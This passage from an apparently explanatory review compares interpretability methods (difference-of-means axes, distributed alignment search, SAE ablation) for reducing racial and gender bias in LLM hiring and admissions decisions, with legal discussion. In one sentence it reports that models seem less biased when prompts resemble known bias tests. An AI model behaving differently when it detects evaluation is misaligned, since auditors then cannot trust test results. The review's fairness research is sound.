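| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.11 |
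| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.10 |

The racial gap fell below 1 point in all four models. The edit also worked when the résumé had no name and the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. In that test, the gap fell from 7.6 points to about 2 in Gemma-3 12B and about 1 in Mistral, and both models now slightly favoured white applicants. Karvonen and Marks consider this their best evidence that the models were reacting to race and not just to a college's prestige. The axis could still include something else that names and colleges both suggest, such as social class.

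They report that the remaining gaps across all tests are typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. These figures are averages over the four instructions, so a gap in favour of one group can cancel a gap in favour of the other. Under one instruction, Gemma-3 12B favoured white applicants by 4.5 points in the college test. Under another, with Meta's page, the edit increased its preference for women from 3.6 points to 5.4. Each interview rate comes from about 222 decisions, so 4.5 points is about ten decisions, and chance could explain some of this variation.

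The edit also changed how many people got interviews. If it only removed the effect of race, the new common rate should usually fall between the two old ones, as it did in Gemma-2 27B. In Gemma-3 12B, both groups ended up about 8 points above the favoured group's old rate. In Mistral, Black applicants lost their advantage without any gain for white applicants. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that doesn't explain the rise in Gemma-3 12B. With General Motors and the top-10% instruction, that model's average acceptance rate rose from 59% to 74%.

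Acceptance never changed by more than 1.8 points in the simple prompts, so a test using only those prompts would have missed both this side effect and the original bias. Plain ablation worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but severely impaired the Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations make it more sensitive to edits.

### Distributed alignment search

Nguyen and Tan wrote much shorter applications. An admissions prompt gives a name, a university, a grade average, and the number of clubs and recommendation letters. A hiring prompt gives a name, a role, years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals. The names came from four lists of 100, one each for Asian, Black, Latino and white applicants. The researchers used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They looked for prompts on which each model treated the races differently, so the original gaps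 don't show how biased these models usually are.

To measure bias, they submitted every profile under all four races, counted "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, and took the standard deviation σ of the four decisions:

bias score = (100/N) Σ σ(four decisions on one profile)

A profile accepted for two races and rejected for the other two contributes 50, and a three-to-one split contributes about 43. Gemma's admissions score of 13.54 therefore means race changed the decision on 27% to 31% of profiles. Its acceptance rates for white and Black applicants were 62% and 50%, a difference of only 12 points, because some changed decisions favored Black applicants over white applicants or involved other groups.

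Instructions didn't solve the problem. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised the admissions score to 19.60 and the hiring score from 8.55 to 20.34. Other wordings lowered the score by making Gemma reject almost everyone, while Llama often accepted nearly everyone.

The researchers then used distributed alignment search, which finds the part of an activation that carries a chosen variable by swapping that part between inputs:

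1. Take two applications, such as one from Scott with good grades and one from Deandre with poor grades.
2. Put Deandre's name on Scott's application and record the model's decision. This is the target answer.
3. Run Scott's original application, but replace part of its activation with the same part of Deandre's.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, adjusting which part to replace until the model gives the target answer as often as possible.

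The replaced part is a subspace, a set of perpendicular directions. If P is the projection onto it, the swap is

h′ = (h − Ph) + Ps

where h is the activation from Scott's application and s is the one from Deandre's. If the activations are (4, 1, 7) and (2, 3, 5), and the subspace consists of the first two coordinates, the result is (2, 3, 7). Ideally, this changes the race that the name suggests and keeps Scott's grades.

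The best subspace for reducing bias in Gemma had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. Swapping it produced the target answer 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring. Llama's subspace had 1,000 of 3,072 dimensions, and swapping it produced the target answer at most 74% of the time. One of the example pairs swaps Gustavo for Mei, so the subspace may include gender as well as race.

To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over applicants of all races. They made this edit at one layer, on the last token of the prompt. The edit cut Gemma's admissions score from 13.54 to 5.75 and its hiring score from 8.55 to 5.31. Race still changed the decision on about 12% of admissions profiles.

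Projecting the subspace out worked better for admissions, with a score of 2.60, but made Gemma reject every job applicant. Removing 500 random directions made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks. Setting a quarter of an activation's dimensions to zero is a drastic change, and the average is probably closer to what later layers normally receive.

Averaging was less reliable in Llama. It lowered the admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58, but raised the hiring score from 26.79 to 37.84. Before the edit, Llama hired 83% of Asian applicants and 50% of white applicants. Afterward, it hired 20% of Asian applicants and 85% of white applicants.

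### Transfer between tasks and prompts

Nguyen and Tan also tested whether a subspace found in one setting reduces bias in another. The table shows the effect of averaging.

| Model | Subspace from | Used on | Score before | Score after | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.3 |
| Gemma | Hiring | Admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 | +0.4 |
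| Gemma | Sentences | Bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.2 |
| Gemma | Bulleted list | Sentences | 10.94 | 6.44 | +2.1 |
| Gemma | Names | Stated race | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.5 |
| Gemma | Stated race | Names | 12.04 | 4.41 | +12.4 |
| Llama | Admissions | Hiring | 27.70 | 0.00 | +29.5 |

About 70% of the improvement in the first row didn't require a race subspace, since removing 500 random directions at the same layer lowered the score to 3.95. Llama's perfect score is meaningless because the edited model hired everyone.

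With the bulleted-list prompt, Gemma's score fell mainly because its acceptance rate dropped from 41% to 4%. Nguyen and Tan describe the new format as a seemingly innocuous change, but the list prompt also stated that the university accepts 20% of applicants, up from 1% in the original prompt, so the layout may not be the only cause. They find it puzzling that transfer in the other direction worked.

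When the prompt stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name, averaging greatly reduced the score. But replacing the whole activation with an average lowered it almost as much, to 5.05, so the race subspace may have contributed little. Gemma's bias also changed direction. The model had accepted white applicants most often when it inferred race from names, but when the prompt stated race, it accepted only 19% of white applicants, compared with 71% of Latino applicants.

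### Why the two studies disagree about transfer

The two studies differ in too many ways to single out one cause. Karvonen and Marks edited models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 or 3 billion. Larger models may represent race more consistently from one prompt to the next. The only comparison within a model family loosely fits this idea, since the edit had larger side effects in Gemma-3 12B than in Gemma-3 27B.

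The location of the edit probably matters more. Nguyen and Tan changed only the last token at the chosen layer, so later layers could still get information about the applicant's name from earlier tokens. One of their controls supports this explanation. When they replaced the whole activation at that point with an average, Gemma's admission rates still ranged from 48% for Black applicants to 61% for white ones, a difference that must have come from elsewhere in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and token, which leaves fewer ways for that information to reach the output.

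The methods also differ in how closely they fit their training examples. Specifying 500 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions takes about a million numbers, and the search for Gemma's admissions subspace used only 2,000 training pairs from one template, so it could easily pick up details of that template. A difference between two averages is much less able to fit such details, and it was computed from scenarios covering many kinds of decision.

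Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure bias. The bias score increases whenever race changes a decision, whichever group benefits. Changes that favour different groups cancel out in a difference in interview rates, and Karvonen and Marks don't report how many decisions still depended on race after the edit.

Which group the model favours should matter less, because the midpoint is the same either way. But a preference for white applicants and one for Black applicants may have different causes inside a model, and one race axis might not capture both.

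### Which groups the models favour

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications for real job advertisements. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

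Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods first over-corrected a bias against Black applicants and then moved closer to neutrality. One model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend. Release date also can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma 2B model that favoured white names in Nguyen and Tan's study dates from 2024.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,336 inputs from the résumé dataset that Karvonen and Marks used. They asked a language model to suggest attributes that might affect a hiring decision, rewrote the résumés to add or remove each attribute, and counted how often the decision changed. Every model favoured women, Black applicants or both by about 3 to 5 points, usually without citing gender or race in its reasoning.

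The same procedure found that one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although nobody had specified that attribute in advance. It offers some of the benefit of label-free discovery without requiring access to a model's activations. It also found many cases in which models did mention gender or race, so the absence of such mentions in Karvonen and Marks's checks may not be typical. Arcuschin and colleagues count a remark that an attribute is "not a factor" as a mention.

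The favoured group can also depend on the question and the type of system. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models rated women as more qualified and hirable but recommended lower pay for them. An edit that equalises interview rates might therefore leave a bias in salaries, a possibility Karvonen and Marks did not test. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit in which embedding-based résumé search favoured white names in 85% of comparisons.

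*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) supports, in a different setting, their finding that instructions are unreliable. Five models favoured women on Japanese résumés even when the prompt told them to disregard the applicant's name and gender.

The midpoint edit has less independent support. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) adapted the hiring task for three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They found no significant gaps in hiring rates and did not try to remove bias. Instead, they built an expertise axis by contrasting sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from beginners. Steering Gemma-2 2B along this axis raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6% in one direction and lowered it to 24.8% in the other.

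Fuentes and Mueller report that applicants' positions on the expertise axis varied by demographic group even though hiring rates did not. The evidence for race and gender is not entirely clear, since one chart's caption describes no significant differences between those groups. If the race and expertise axes overlap, moving applicants along the race axis would also change the model's representation of their expertise. That could explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted more people of both races after the midpoint edit, but nobody has tested this.

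### Comparisons with SAE features

Karvonen and Marks briefly explored whether SAE features could predict bias. They ranked features about a quarter of the way through each model by their estimated effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No". Models with more race and gender features near the top tended to show larger gaps on realistic prompts. The ranking could in principle give a warning before a gap appears. But they had few models and many possible ways to analyse them, and the method did not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail. They did not try removing the features.

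Shan and Mueller removed SAE features in word-association tasks rather than hiring decisions. They zeroed the 100 features per layer with the largest effect on labelling names by race or gender. For race, this reduced stereotyping of professions by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. For gender, stereotyping fell by only 6.1%, and accuracy on names rose slightly.

The results depended heavily on which features were chosen. One set, which ranked highly by both effect and correlation with the group, increased racial stereotyping by more than 95%. Another set, chosen by correlation alone, reduced accuracy on names by 14.5% with little benefit. Even the most successful race edit increased stereotypes about janitors and carpenters while reducing them for engineers and developers.

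Many of the influential features responded to formal or technical language, not to words about race or gender. Someone choosing features by their descriptions would probably have overlooked them. This may also help explain why removing named race features had so little effect in the clinical notes.

In their best cases, the labelled edits in this section removed a larger share of the bias than edits to features found without labels, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen language. The difference in means scored 84.5 out of 100 when computed from the original activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE features. Principal component analysis scored 15.1. SAEs were available at only five layers, and according to the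 survey, researchers can't tell from these results why the SAEs did worse.

For a known attribute such as race, the evidence favours a direction built from labelled examples. Better feature selection could change this ranking, but even *Steering LLMs?*, which defends SAEs, describes feature steering as controlled damage that makes a model less useful in production.

### What template tests miss

Other studies confirm that small changes to a test can alter the bias it measures. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used "he" less and "they" more when a prompt resembled a familiar bias test. A model could therefore look less biased in an evaluation than in ordinary use. *Breaking the Benchmark* (2025) found that measured bias also shifted when researchers added context that left a question's meaning unchanged.

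Bias results also depend on how the question is framed. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) put nine bias benchmarks into a common format and found that asking a model about two groups separately gives systematically different results from asking it to compare them. According to *DeFrame* (2026), existing debiasing prompts reduce bias on average but do not make a model's answers consistent across such changes in framing.

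Templates may still be good enough for building an axis. Karvonen and Marks built theirs from synthetic scenarios, and the edit worked on real résumés. Simple tests had wrongly suggested that the models would treat those résumés fairly, so testing the edit requires more realistic inputs than building it does.

Decisions can also get worse while the gap between groups shrinks. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared a model's answers with its "blind" answers, given when the prompt contained no race or gender. The 65 scenarios were adapted from the collection that supplied Karvonen and Marks's axes. The table gives the average distance from the blind answer, measured by the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No".

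| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, which would have counted as an improvement in a matched-pair test, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blind answers. Comparison with the blind answers would also be a good test of the midpoint edit, especially in Gemma-3 12B, where acceptance rose so much.

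Christian and Mazor propose letting a model send a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of itself. This works if the model can delete the words that reveal race or gender, but the models sometimes left in pronouns such as "he" or "she". A résumé is harder to redact because an employer may want to know which college an applicant attended. The midpoint edit reduced the racial gap without deleting the college.

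### Whether the correction is itself unequal treatment

Employers have legal reasons to fix biased screening software. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. But US employment law prohibits employers from treating anyone differently because of race, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars them from adjusting employment test scores by race.

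The midpoint edit responds to race signals when the model makes its decision, even if nobody enters the applicant's race. It moves a typical Black applicant and a typical white applicant in opposite directions along the axis. In Mistral, it lowered the interview rate for Black applicants from 45.5% to 32.7% and barely changed the rate for white applicants. A Black applicant who lost an interview this way could argue that the employer had made a racial adjustment.

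The employer could reply that the edit applies one formula to everybody and has the same purpose as covering the names on résumés. The unedited model was already treating applicants differently by race, so leaving it alone would not have been neutral. This defence is stronger if the edited decisions match those the model makes when it can't see race. If both groups' acceptance rates shift for some other reason, as they seem to have done in Gemma-3 12B, the comparison is less convincing.

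With Nguyen and Tan's method, one applicant's result can depend on who else applied that day if the employer averages over the current batch. The employer could avoid this by using a fixed average from earlier applications.

Finding the direction without labels would not settle the legal question. Zeroing an SAE feature for race changes the model's activations only on résumés that activate that feature, so the edit also depends on race signals at the time of the decision.
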